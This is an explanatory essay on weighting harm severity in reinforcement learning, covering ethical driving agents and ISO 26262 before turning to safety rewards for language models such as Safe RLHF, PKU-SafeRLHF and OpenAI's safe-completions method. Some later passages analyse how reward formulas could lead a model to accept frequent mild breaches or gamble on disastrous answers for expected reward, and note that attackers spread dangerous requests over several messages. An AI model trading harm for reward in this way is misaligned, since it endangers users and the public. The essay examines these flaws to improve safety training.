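A driving agent that loses one point for every collision has no incentive to choose a bump at walking pace over a crash at 70 km/h. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) used such a reward, with 1 point for reaching the goal and −1 for any collision. Its safe agent could choose only actions classed as acceptable and had a collision rate of 0.00% in simulation, so the size of the penalty didn't matter.

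Every moving car carries some risk of a collision, so it helps to know which collisions are worse. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises rewards based on collision risk for leaving out severity. Some designers penalise hitting a pedestrian more than hitting a car, or account for impact speed. The review adds that it is hard to assign a collision a particular severity level.

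Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained an agent to drive a simulated car, using a cost equal to the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The agent, EthicAR, chooses a speed, a road position and a planning time of up to two seconds, and conventional controllers steer the car. It earns reward for smooth progress, while an adjustable penalty keeps its expected total cost near a limit. Li and Okhrin revised the paper in November 2025 and retitled it *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, but the figures here come from the earlier version.

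### The chance of a collision

A neural network predicts where nearby vehicles will be over the planning time, and how uncertain each prediction is. For pedestrians and cyclists, Li and Okhrin used their recorded paths with random noise added. The software then draws a rectangle around the car and another around each road user's most likely position. If the rectangles don't overlap, the collision probability P is 0. If they do, it is

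$$P=e^{-D^2/2}$$

where D is the distance between the two positions, measured in standard deviations of the prediction. A distance of 1 gives a probability of 0.61, and a distance of 3 gives 0.01.

The calculation is fast, but it can be badly wrong. Suppose two cars, each 4.5 metres long, are in line and their centres are expected to be 4 metres apart, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. They have about a 69% chance of colliding. If the positions in the formula are the cars' centres, the formula gives only 0.03%, because it uses the cars' length only to determine whether their predicted positions overlap. It gives a predicted near miss a probability of zero, however uncertain the prediction is.

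### The harm a collision would do

Li and Okhrin took their harm formula from *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. The algorithm is a planner and doesn't learn by trial and error. It generates many paths, calculates the risk each poses to every road user, and follows the best-scoring path until the next time step, when it plans again.

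The harm to road user A in a collision with B depends mainly on how abruptly A's speed changes:

$$u=\sqrt{(v_A-v_B\cos\alpha)^2+(v_B\sin\alpha)^2}$$

$$\Delta v_A=u\cdot\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}$$

$$H=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_a}}$$

Here m is mass, v is speed, α is the angle between the two objects' directions of travel, and u is the speed at which they approach each other. Because of the mass ratio, the lighter object undergoes the larger change in velocity. Li and Okhrin used c₀ = 4.457 and c₁ = 0.177, with c_a = 0.244 for a side impact and −0.431 for a rear impact.

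In this example, two 1,500 kg cars may collide where their paths cross at right angles. The speeds and probabilities below are invented. Li and Okhrin don't give the unit of Δv, so the example uses metres per second, which they use for other speeds.

| | Slow crossing | Fast crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each car | 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 20 m/s (72 km/h) |
| Change in speed, Δv | 3.54 m/s | 14.14 m/s |
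| Harm H, side impact | 0.027 | 0.153 |
| Probability of a collision | 2% | 0.5% |
| Risk, P × H | 0.00054 | 0.00077 |

For the fast crossing, the calculation is

$$H=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,4.457-0.177\times14.14-0.244}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{1.71}}=0.153$$

An agent would choose the fast crossing if it minimised collision probability, but the slow one if it minimised P × H, even though a collision there is four times as likely.

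H is itself the probability of an injury of level 3 ("serious") or higher on a standard medical scale, and Geisslinger and colleagues fitted its formula to US crash records. P × H therefore estimates the probability that somebody is seriously injured. This is still the probability definition of risk, applied to a narrower failure than "any collision". A broken thigh and a death both count as a serious injury, and Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoided judging whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. Even at zero speed, the formula gives a harm of 0.015 for a side impact and 0.0075 for a rear one. Because H cannot exceed 1, the worst possible collision counts for at most about 134 times as much as the mildest.

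### One cost for everyone on the road

Each possible collision has two risks, one for the car's occupants and one for the other party. For each pair, Li and Okhrin keep the highest risk at any moment in the planning time. They then combine the risks of all road users into one cost, which has three terms with equal weights:

- The average risk, which they call the Bayes principle.
- The average difference in risk between two road users, called the equality principle.
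- The greatest possible harm, raised to a power γ of at least 1, called the maximin principle.

The maximin term leaves out probability. With γ = 1, it makes up 98% of the cost of the slow crossing and more than 99% of the fast one. The agent's cost would then be lower for a *certain* slow collision than for a one-in-a-million chance of a fast one. This is the same excessive pessimism as in the worst-case methods described earlier. With γ = 2, the one-in-a-million chance has the lower cost. Li and Okhrin list their other settings but no value for γ. The reward also discourages the certain collision by subtracting 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist.

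### Replaying dangerous moments

Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the cost is close to zero at most steps. An agent that learns from a random sample of its past steps would seldom see a dangerous one. EthicAR instead replays a step more often when its predictions for that step were badly wrong. The priority of a step is

$$p=\omega_r|\delta_r|+\omega_c|\delta_c|$$

where δ_r is the error in predicted reward and δ_c the error in predicted cost. The weights add up to 1 and shift with the ratio of the errors, within limits, so the cost error can receive between 1/6 and 5/6 of the weight. In a dangerous moment that the agent failed to foresee, δ_c is large and the step comes up repeatedly.

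Replaying accidents more often could make them seem more common than they are, so the algorithm reduces the influence of each replay of a frequently replayed step. By the end of training this correction is complete, so if the agent replays one step 100 times as often as another, each replay of it counts for a hundredth as much. Prioritised replay helps the agent learn from rare accidents sooner, but it doesn't make a severe injury count for more.

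### What the driving tests compared

Li and Okhrin trained the agents on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, and tested them on 75 others. The table gives average risk scores, using the strictest of three cost limits for the agents that have one. The agent with no risk term and the one that subtracts risk from the reward have no cost limit.

| Agent | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
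|---|---|---|
| No risk term | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Limits only the car's own risk | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Limits everyone's risk (EthicAR) | 0.071 | 0.029 |
| Same, with ordinary replay | 0.165 | 0.049 |
| Same, without a memory of earlier steps | 0.213 | 0.046 |
| Subtracts everyone's risk from the reward | 0.158 | 0.045 |

EthicAR reduced the risk to others by 82% compared with the agent that had no risk term. The agent that limited only its own risk already achieved a 75% reduction, since avoiding collisions also protects other people. Including everyone's risk reduced the risk to others by a further 17–44%, depending on the cost limit, but the standard deviations across scenes were about as large as the averages. Without the memory of earlier steps, the agent that included everyone's risk posed *more* risk to others than its counterpart that limited only its own risk, at all three cost limits.

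These comparisons can't show whether severity was useful, because the selfish agent also multiplied probability by harm and the agent with no risk term used neither. A direct test would set H to 1 for every collision, adjust the cost limit, retrain the agent and compare injuries, or at least impact speeds. The scores in the table wouldn't be enough, because they are calculated with the same formula as the risk that EthicAR learned to reduce.

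The individual scenes are easier to interpret. On a two-way road with oncoming traffic, EthicAR stayed behind a cyclist while the other agents tried to overtake. In another, EthicAR had priority but a car turned into its path. EthicAR gave way, while the agent with no risk term and the one with ordinary replay both crashed. Li and Okhrin chose these scenes as examples of everyday dilemmas, so the scenes don't show how often the agents differ.

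### Three separate ratings in ISO 26262

Car manufacturers already assess severity when they design brakes, steering and other electronic systems. ISO 26262, the international standard for this work, requires engineers to rate each hazardous event on three separate scales.

| Rating | Question | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly could people be hurt? | S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal) |
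| Exposure | How often is the car in a situation where the fault would be dangerous? | E0 (almost never) to E4 (more than about 10% of driving time) |
| Controllability | Could the driver or somebody else still prevent the harm? | C0 (generally yes) to C3 (difficult or impossible) |

A table in the standard converts the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous design and testing. When no rating is 0, adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

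If brakes could lock without warning on a fast road, an engineer might rate the event S3, E4 and C3, which gives level D. For random hardware faults, the target for level D is fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. The ratings don't include the likelihood of the fault itself, which the manufacturer then has to reduce, just as aviation limits the likelihood of failures in each severity class.

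The ratings do allow lower exposure to offset higher severity. A fault that could kill someone but is dangerous in less than 1% of driving time (S3, E2, C3) receives level B. So does one that could cause only light or moderate injuries but is dangerous in more than 10% of driving time (S1, E4, C3). Because the ratings are kept separate instead of being multiplied into a single number, an engineer can still see why the two faults received the same level and deal with them differently.

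ISO 26262 has two limitations for a learned driver. It covers malfunctions, but a policy can cross a junction too fast with every component working. A companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with such hazards. Controllability in ISO 26262 also often relies on a human driver who can brake or steer, and a driverless car has none. Waymo bases its safety case on the "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase that ISO 26262 also uses to define safety. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the company argues that its software doesn't drive distracted, angry or drunk, but that developers have to weigh this against new risks.

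### How far to trust an injury estimate

The harm formula uses only speed, mass, angle and area of impact. An older pedestrian is more likely to die in the same collision, but the formula ignores age because Geisslinger and colleagues wanted to avoid discriminating between people. They acknowledge that bias in the model would carry over into the car's decisions.

Small errors can change a decision. If the speed coefficient c₁ were a quarter lower, the fast crossing would be only 3.8 times as harmful as the slow one, and the agent would choose the fast one. The missing unit of speed is also a concern. Li and Okhrin report a risk of 0.7 in a left-turn scene, so H must have been at least 0.7. If the formula takes metres per second, that requires a change in speed of about 103 km/h in a side impact, but two equal cars colliding head-on at the simulation's limit of 80 km/h would each change speed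 by only 80 km/h. If the formula takes kilometres per hour, a change of 29 km/h is enough, but it would then give a 50% chance of serious injury at about 24 km/h, which seems far too high for people in a modern car.

Geisslinger and colleagues found more direct evidence that estimated risk can differ from actual harm. They ran three planners through 2,000 simulated scenarios. Among the 100 highest risks, the planner that took everyone's risk into account posed much less risk to pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish planner. But in the simulated collisions, the two planners did similar amounts of harm to people outside the car. The researchers attribute this mismatch between risk and harm to the simplified risk model and the small number of accidents.

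Leaving severity out because of this uncertainty means setting H to 1 for every collision. That is also an injury model, and a worse one, because it assumes that speed makes no difference. If the crossing example uses kilometres per hour instead, the harm ratio rises from 5.7 to 8.0, but the agent still chooses the slow crossing. The model's errors matter most when the two risks are close, and in those cases a designer could make the car choose the lower speed.

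### Whom the car puts in danger

A severity estimate can also direct danger towards particular people. Suppose that a car of 1,500 kg can't avoid a crash and has to hit either a lorry of 15,000 kg or a motorcyclist, who weighs 250 kg with the motorcycle. The closing speed is 28.3 m/s in both cases, and both are side impacts. Li and Okhrin's published coefficients give these harms:

| | Hits the lorry | Hits the motorcyclist |
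|---|---|---|
| Harm to the car's occupants | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Harm to the other party | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Average over all three road users | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Average difference | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Greatest harm | 0.58 | 0.52 |

All three terms of the "ethical" cost favour hitting the motorcyclist. The selfish cost favours it even more strongly, because the car's occupants would be almost unharmed.

Part of the problem is that the formula treats the rider as if a car body protected them. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted separate models for protected and unprotected road users, but Li and Okhrin list only one set of coefficients. With γ = 1, the choice would reverse if the estimated harm to the rider were above about 0.58. Li and Okhrin suggest giving extra weight to vulnerable road users, and increasing the rider's harm by a fifth would be enough to reverse the choice. That protects the motorcyclist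 by putting the car's occupants in more danger, so the weight still needs a justification. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) criticises planners that consider risk only from the car's side, and proposes one that can switch to the perspective of any other road user.

The equality term can make the total fall when one person's risk rises and nobody becomes safer. Suppose two people have risks of 0.001 and 0.003. The average and the difference are both 0.002, for a total of 0.004. If the car doubled the safer person's risk to 0.002, the average would rise to 0.0025 but the difference would fall to 0.001, so the total would fall to 0.0035. The same happens with any number of road users when the two terms have equal weights, because raising the lowest risk always reduces the average difference by more than it raises the average. Philosophers call this the levelling-down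 objection to equality.

### Limits and reasons instead of sums

Some people object to adding up risks across people. If one path exposes ten pedestrians to a risk of 0.001 each and another exposes one cyclist to a risk of 0.008, the second has the lower total. The cyclist can reasonably ask why a small benefit to each of ten people should justify a much larger danger to one. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, instead treat road users as having moral claims on how the car behaves.

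A limit on the risk to any one person could protect the cyclist. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner rejects a path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk if another path is available, so a limit of 0.005 would rule out the path that endangers the cyclist. When every path exceeds the limit, the planner ignores speed and comfort and considers only risk, so it can still choose a path where a hard constraint would forbid them all. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision Making* (2023) proposes setting the limit by comparison with other means of transport, and found that lower limits could reduce risk in 2,000 simulated scenarios. But a limit on each manoeuvre doesn't limit the total risk from many manoeuvres. If 1,000 cars pass a cyclist in a year, each at a limit of a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury, the cyclist's chance of serious injury that year is about one in a thousand.

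Geisslinger and colleagues also give less weight to people who created the danger, such as a pedestrian who runs into the road to make a car stop. They concede that a car can't tell this person from someone running for their life. They left the principle out of their tests because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. The formula in the preprint also seems to contain a mistake, because it divides everyone's risk by the number of road users but doesn't divide the deduction for responsibility. With four road users, a pedestrian judged half responsible would have a weight of 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so the planner would gain by endangering them, which Geisslinger and colleagues say they intended to prevent.

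Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, makes the more basic objection that using rewards to teach ethical behaviour usually assumes that only consequences determine what is right, which many moral philosophers reject. Her agent instead learns rules that connect facts to obligations. While delivering a package across a narrow bridge, it must not push anyone off and must rescue anyone who is drowning. When the agent overlooks a reason, a person or group corrects it, and it adds a rule. A safety filter can then block forbidden actions, while ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the agent how to carry out a rescue.

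Similar rules could forbid a car from overtaking a cyclist too closely, without anyone having to estimate the cyclist's injuries. Conflicting obligations are harder to handle. Dargasz's agent follows an order of priority, and in one of her examples it pushes a person off the bridge to reach someone who is drowning. Whether that is defensible depends partly on how likely each person is to die. Dargasz describes the neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a weakness of the approach, and proposes that future agents use expected outcomes to decide which reason takes priority.

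## Severity levels in the training of language models

A car's software can estimate how severe an injury would be from speed and mass, but no such formula exists for the harm done by a text, so someone has to read it and judge. To train a language model by reinforcement learning, developers have it answer many prompts while people, or a second model that imitates their judgements, score the answers. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely, so severity influences what the model learns only if it affects the scores.

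### A cost learned from comparisons

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) treated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a constrained Markov decision process. Crowdworkers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons were used to train a reward model, and the harmlessness comparisons and safety labels to train a separate cost model.

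Let C₁ be the cost of the answer that people judged more harmful and C₂ the cost of the other. Let s be 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The cost model learns by minimising

$$-\log\sigma(C_1-C_2)-\log\sigma(s_1C_1)-\log\sigma(s_2C_2),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The first term is small when the more harmful answer has the higher cost. The other two are small when unsafe answers have positive costs and safe ones negative costs. If two unsafe answers have costs of 3 and 1, the loss is 0.49 when the more harmful answer has the cost of 3, and 2.49 when it has the cost of 1.

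The size of a cost measures how predictable people's judgements are, not how much harm an answer does. In the model, σ(C₁ − C₂) is the probability that a person will judge the first answer more harmful than the second. An imaginary borderline answer has a cost of zero, so a person has a 95% chance of judging an answer with a cost of 3 worse than borderline. A cost of 6 raises that chance to 99.8%, but doesn't mean twice the harm. An insult that 99% of people would judge worse than borderline should have a cost of 4.6, while disguised bomb-making instructions would have a cost of only 1.4 if 80% of people noticed the danger.

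The comparisons are also only between answers to the same prompt. Nobody had to decide whether a bad answer about insults was worse than a bad answer about poisons, and the safety label only determines whether each answer's score should be above or below zero.

Even so, the comparisons helped, because training improved harmlessness much less when Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with an ordinary safe-or-unsafe classifier. After three rounds of the full method, the share of harmful answers to their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Harmfulness rankings were harder to learn than safety labels, though. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds matched people's rankings 70% of the time and their safety labels 86% of the time.

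### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

Ideally, no answer would have a cost above zero. Dai and colleagues found this hard to guarantee, so they limited the average instead:

$$\mathbb{E}[C]\le -d$$

A larger d makes the limit stricter. An adjustable penalty like the ones tested in Safety Gym enforced the limit, and it balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100.

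In the robot experiments, a safe step had a cost of zero. Here a safe answer has a negative cost, so it can cancel out an unsafe one. Suppose unsafe answers cost 2, safe answers cost −6 and the limit d is 0. Three-quarters of the answers could then be unsafe without exceeding the limit. With negative costs, the inequality that uses a cost budget to bound the probability of failure no longer applies. Wachi and colleagues explicitly assume non-negative costs when they compare constraints.

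*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation" and removes it by counting every negative cost as zero. Late in training, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, but only a few were under the new method. The experiment differed from Dai and colleagues', so its results don't contradict their 2.45%.

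Other successors have changed the constraint in different ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the average cost meets its limit, but individual answers can still be very harmful. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another method, RAD, that constrains the distribution of costs instead of their average. This could control the worst answers more directly, if those answers have the highest costs.

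### Three levels of harm

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset with explicit severity levels. The dataset contains 265,000 answers to 44,600 prompts, with labels for 19 categories of harm. Each unsafe answer also has one of three severity levels, based on the possible impact and who would have to deal with it.

| Level | Impact | Response needed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or limited social impact, within the law | Simple personal measures |
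| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, possibly death | Government or professional help |
| Severe | Harm to groups, such as mass casualties or large economic losses | National or international resources |

These levels are much coarser than the FAA's. A serious injury and one person's death both count as moderate. The annotators' guidelines also don't always follow the definitions. In one example, a model advises a pupil to lure a classmate into an alley and beat him with an iron rod. The guidelines class this as minor because the injuries are unlikely to be life-threatening, even though a minor harm is supposed to be legal.

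Crowdworkers agreed with the quality control team 85.1% of the time and with the researchers 83.8% of the time. Ji and colleagues don't report separate figures for severity. GPT-4 had suggested labels and explained them to the annotators, so some of the agreement may reflect shared advice.

The severity levels were used to train a moderation classifier, a program that checks answers after a language model has written them. The classifier distinguished safe from unsafe answers with 93% accuracy but was less reliable at identifying the severity level.

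| Label | Share of such answers it found | Share of its labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, at any level | 94% | 91% |
| Minor | 47% | 52% |
| Moderate | 85% | 77% |
| Severe | 64% | 71% |

A developer who used this classifier to block only severe answers would therefore miss about a third of them.

Ji and colleagues also trained language models on the new data, but the cost model again learned from safe-or-unsafe labels. The severity levels affected this training only indirectly, through the prompt generator, which had to write questions of increasing severity. In 87–92% of comparisons, the resulting models were judged more harmless than models trained on an older dataset. Since the prompts, answers and annotation process had all changed, this result doesn't show that severity labels helped.

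There is some evidence that a cost model can learn about severity without being trained on severity levels. When people graded the safety of various models' answers, answers with worse grades tended to have higher costs, and the boundary between safe and unsafe was close to a cost of zero. The costs may therefore follow severity on average, even though the loss function doesn't require it.

### Grading the answer instead of the request

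OpenAI made severity part of the reward when it trained GPT-5, using a method described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). The company's earlier models had learned to decide from the request whether to answer fully or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, its o3 model gave a user technical details about igniting fireworks remotely, but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same details.

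The new method starts with examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one grader gives each answer a helpfulness score h and another a safety score s, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$r=h\cdot s$$

An answer gets s = 1 if it follows the content policy, an intermediate score if its breach is borderline or mild, and s = 0 if its breach is severe or definite. A refusal can also get a high helpfulness score if it gives a reason and offers useful alternatives.

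Suppose a detailed answer has h = 0.9 and s = 0.5, while a general answer has h = 0.6 and s = 1. The rewards are 0.45 and 0.60, so training favours the general answer. If the detailed answer contained only a slight breach, with s = 0.8, its reward would be 0.72 and training would favour it instead.

The reward distinguishes between mild breaches but not between severe ones. Detailed instructions for stealing a car and for making a biological weapon would both score zero if the grader considered both definite breaches. A completely useless answer also scores zero, so a model that gives a disastrous answer loses only the reward it could have earned. If a model had a one-in-five chance of giving a disastrous answer and otherwise earned 0.9, its average reward would be 0.72, more than the 0.60 for the general answer. Training would favour the general answer only if the risk exceeded one in three.

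Better alternatives lower the risk that a model can take while still maximizing its expected reward. If the general answer had h = 0.8, that one-in-three threshold would fall to one in nine. Rewarding useful refusals therefore makes the model safer as well as more helpful.

### Fewer failures and milder failures

Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. In a controlled experiment, both models had the same architecture and data apart from their safety training. The new method made answers safer when a request could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe otherwise. A second comparison, between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differed in many other ways, found safety gains of 9 percentage points on these dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones.

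People then compared answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model had written which answer.

| | Refusal training | Safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated safe or borderline safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

In both comparisons, the worst failures fell by a larger proportion than failures overall. In the controlled experiment, the share of answers rated unsafe or borderline unsafe fell by about a quarter, from 13% to 10%, while the share in the worst category fell by a third. From o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, the first share fell by about a third and the second by about half.

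Another test used 620 prompts related to biological risks. The grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. Its harmfulness scale combines likelihood with severity, so this improvement could mean that the possible harms were less serious, less likely or both.

The number of failures and their severity can change in opposite directions. A model trained to refuse tends to give either nothing or everything, so its mistakes can be detailed. A model trained to give general answers may attempt more requests and include slightly too much detail more often. These invented figures show the effect on 1,000 answers:

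| | Refuses or answers fully | Gives general answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 50 | 60 |
| Of these, serious | 20 | 9 |
| Of these, mild | 30 | 51 |

The second model fails more often, but does less harm if a serious failure is worse than two mild ones. Something similar may have happened in the controlled experiment, where safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the additional failures were probably less severe.

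The share of failures that are serious can mislead by itself. If the first model produced another 83 mild failures, that share would fall from 40% to 15% with no fewer serious failures. Yuan and colleagues guard against this by also reporting severity across all answers, and the more severe categories shrank there too.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) uses a similar pair of measures for harmful answers that an automated safety judge misses during training. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful and the judge misses 10 of them. If training reduces the harmful answers to 20 and the missed ones to 8, the judge misses fewer harmful answers, but the share it misses rises from 10% to 40%. The same could happen with severity, because training removes the failures that a grader recognises as severe and may leave a growing share that it underrates.

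The controlled experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from grading severity, because it also changed the example answers, the focus on the request and the reward for helpfulness. A direct test would train one model with graded safety scores and another with the same scores rounded to 0 or 1, but Yuan and colleagues report no such comparison.

### Severity in newer reward designs

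Some researchers have since trained models to rank failures by severity. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a reward model that ranked violations more accurately than its competitors, mainly because its training data included pairs that differed in severity. However, the researchers constructed most of the test pairs the same way as the training pairs, and none of the competitors had explicitly learned to rank answers.

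*SafeGen-LLM* (2026) strictly ranks the failures in robot plans written by a language model. A plan that breaks a safety rule always scores lower than one that attempts an impossible action, which scores lower than one that only misses its goal. This ranking requires no numerical estimate of harm, but plans that break safety rules can still differ greatly in the damage they would do.

Other recent designs use a single penalty for all unsafe answers. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) scores every unsafe answer −1, a safe answer 1.25 and a safe, friendly answer 2.5, so the score varies with friendliness but not with the severity of harm. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives every unsafe answer a safety score of zero.

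*TherapyGym* (2026), which trains therapy chatbots, applies the same penalty to four kinds of safety violation. Removing the penalty raised the violation rate from 0.13 to 0.43. Penalties two and ten times as large often destabilised training, as large penalties can when training robots. A designer who wanted the worst violation to count for a hundred times the mildest would have to fit both penalties into a narrow range, or use separate limits.

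### How reliably people and models rate severity

A severity score is useful for training only if different raters would give similar scores. Researchers often measure agreement with a coefficient called α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. In *DisaBench* (2026), four people rated prompts involving harms to disabled people. Their α was 0.63 for harmfulness but only 0.43–0.56 for different aspects of severity. They disagreed mainly about absolute levels, but ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order. They also tended to give higher ratings to categories related to their own disabilities.

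Agreement can be higher, as in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), which reports an α of 0.80 for ratings of harmful answers. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), most disagreements were about whether an answer was "not at all" or "mildly" harmful, and people almost never gave ratings at opposite ends of the scale. These results support using a few broad classes rather than precise weights. They also suggest that a graded reward is least reliable around mild breaches, where OpenAI's safety score makes its finest distinctions.

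Language models agree with one another more than people do, but this doesn't make them more accurate. *StereoTales* (2026) compared how models and people rated the harm of 1,580 associations between social groups and attributes. On a five-point scale, the typical spread was 0.61 points among models and 1.00 among people. The models also avoided the highest rating. If a model used as a grader in training did the same, the reward would understate the difference between serious and extreme harm.

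Checks against experts can miss such errors. *MHSafeEval* (2026) tested a model that rated the harmfulness of mental health conversations from 1 to 5. The experts judged only whether each conversation was harmful, so the researchers counted every rating of 2 or more as harmful. The model detected over 90% of the conversations that the experts considered harmful, but it would have had the same score if its 2s and 5s had been swapped.

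### Judging text without seeing its consequences

Even a reliable rating only describes what might happen after someone reads an answer. Instructions for a dangerous chemical may contain an error that makes them useless, while a plausible mistake about medicine may kill someone. A rating can also depend more on the topic than on what the answer says. In one PKU-SafeRLHF example, both answers to a question about stealing government secrets are labelled "severe", although they describe deceptive emails only in general terms and give a reader little practical help.

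The developers address this partly through their instructions. Ji and colleagues tell annotators to consider possible later effects without speculating too far. Under OpenAI's policy, the grader considers whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier. This resembles comparing a medical treatment with a reference action, because information that a user could easily find elsewhere adds little harm. The grader still has to guess what the user knows and can do. Waiting for real consequences would often be worse, since developers cannot publish bomb-making instructions to find out how many people use them.

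### The same answer for different users

The same fireworks request could come from a licensed technician or from someone planning an attack, so no single severity score is right for both. If one in 10,000 people who ask a question would use the answer to do 1,000,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 100 units per answer. If the proportion is one in a million, the expected harm of answering the same question is 1 unit.

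OpenAI replies that a model usually can't verify a user's intentions, so it should limit the detail in its answer instead of guessing. But if a user states an intention to cause harm, the policy says the model should refuse to give even general information. Limiting detail protects against users who hide a bad purpose, but it also deprives the technician of useful information.

A user may also spread a request over several messages. Yuan and colleagues note that attackers often start with a general discussion and gradually ask for operational details. Dai and colleagues' method handled only single exchanges, and they proposed extending it to longer conversations. A grader that scores each answer separately could rate every answer as mild, even if together they form a complete set of dangerous instructions.

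### Tolerating mild breaches

A graded penalty can make frequent mild breaches worthwhile. Under OpenAI's formula, a detailed answer with a helpfulness score (h) of 0.9 earns more reward than a safe alternative with h = 0.6 whenever the detailed answer's safety score is above 0.67. If a similar choice arises in millions of conversations, training favours the small breach each time. A reward of zero for any breach would remove that incentive, but it would give the model no reason to make an unsafe answer less dangerous.

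Yuan and colleagues can reply that definite violations already score zero and that intermediate scores are for borderline cases. Their human reviewers also found fewer unsafe answers overall, so the new training did not simply replace serious failures with a larger number of mild ones. But they tested this with only one set of graders and one policy. A developer who gave mild breaches higher safety scores could get a different result, and would need a separate limit on such breaches so that helpfulness could not offset them.
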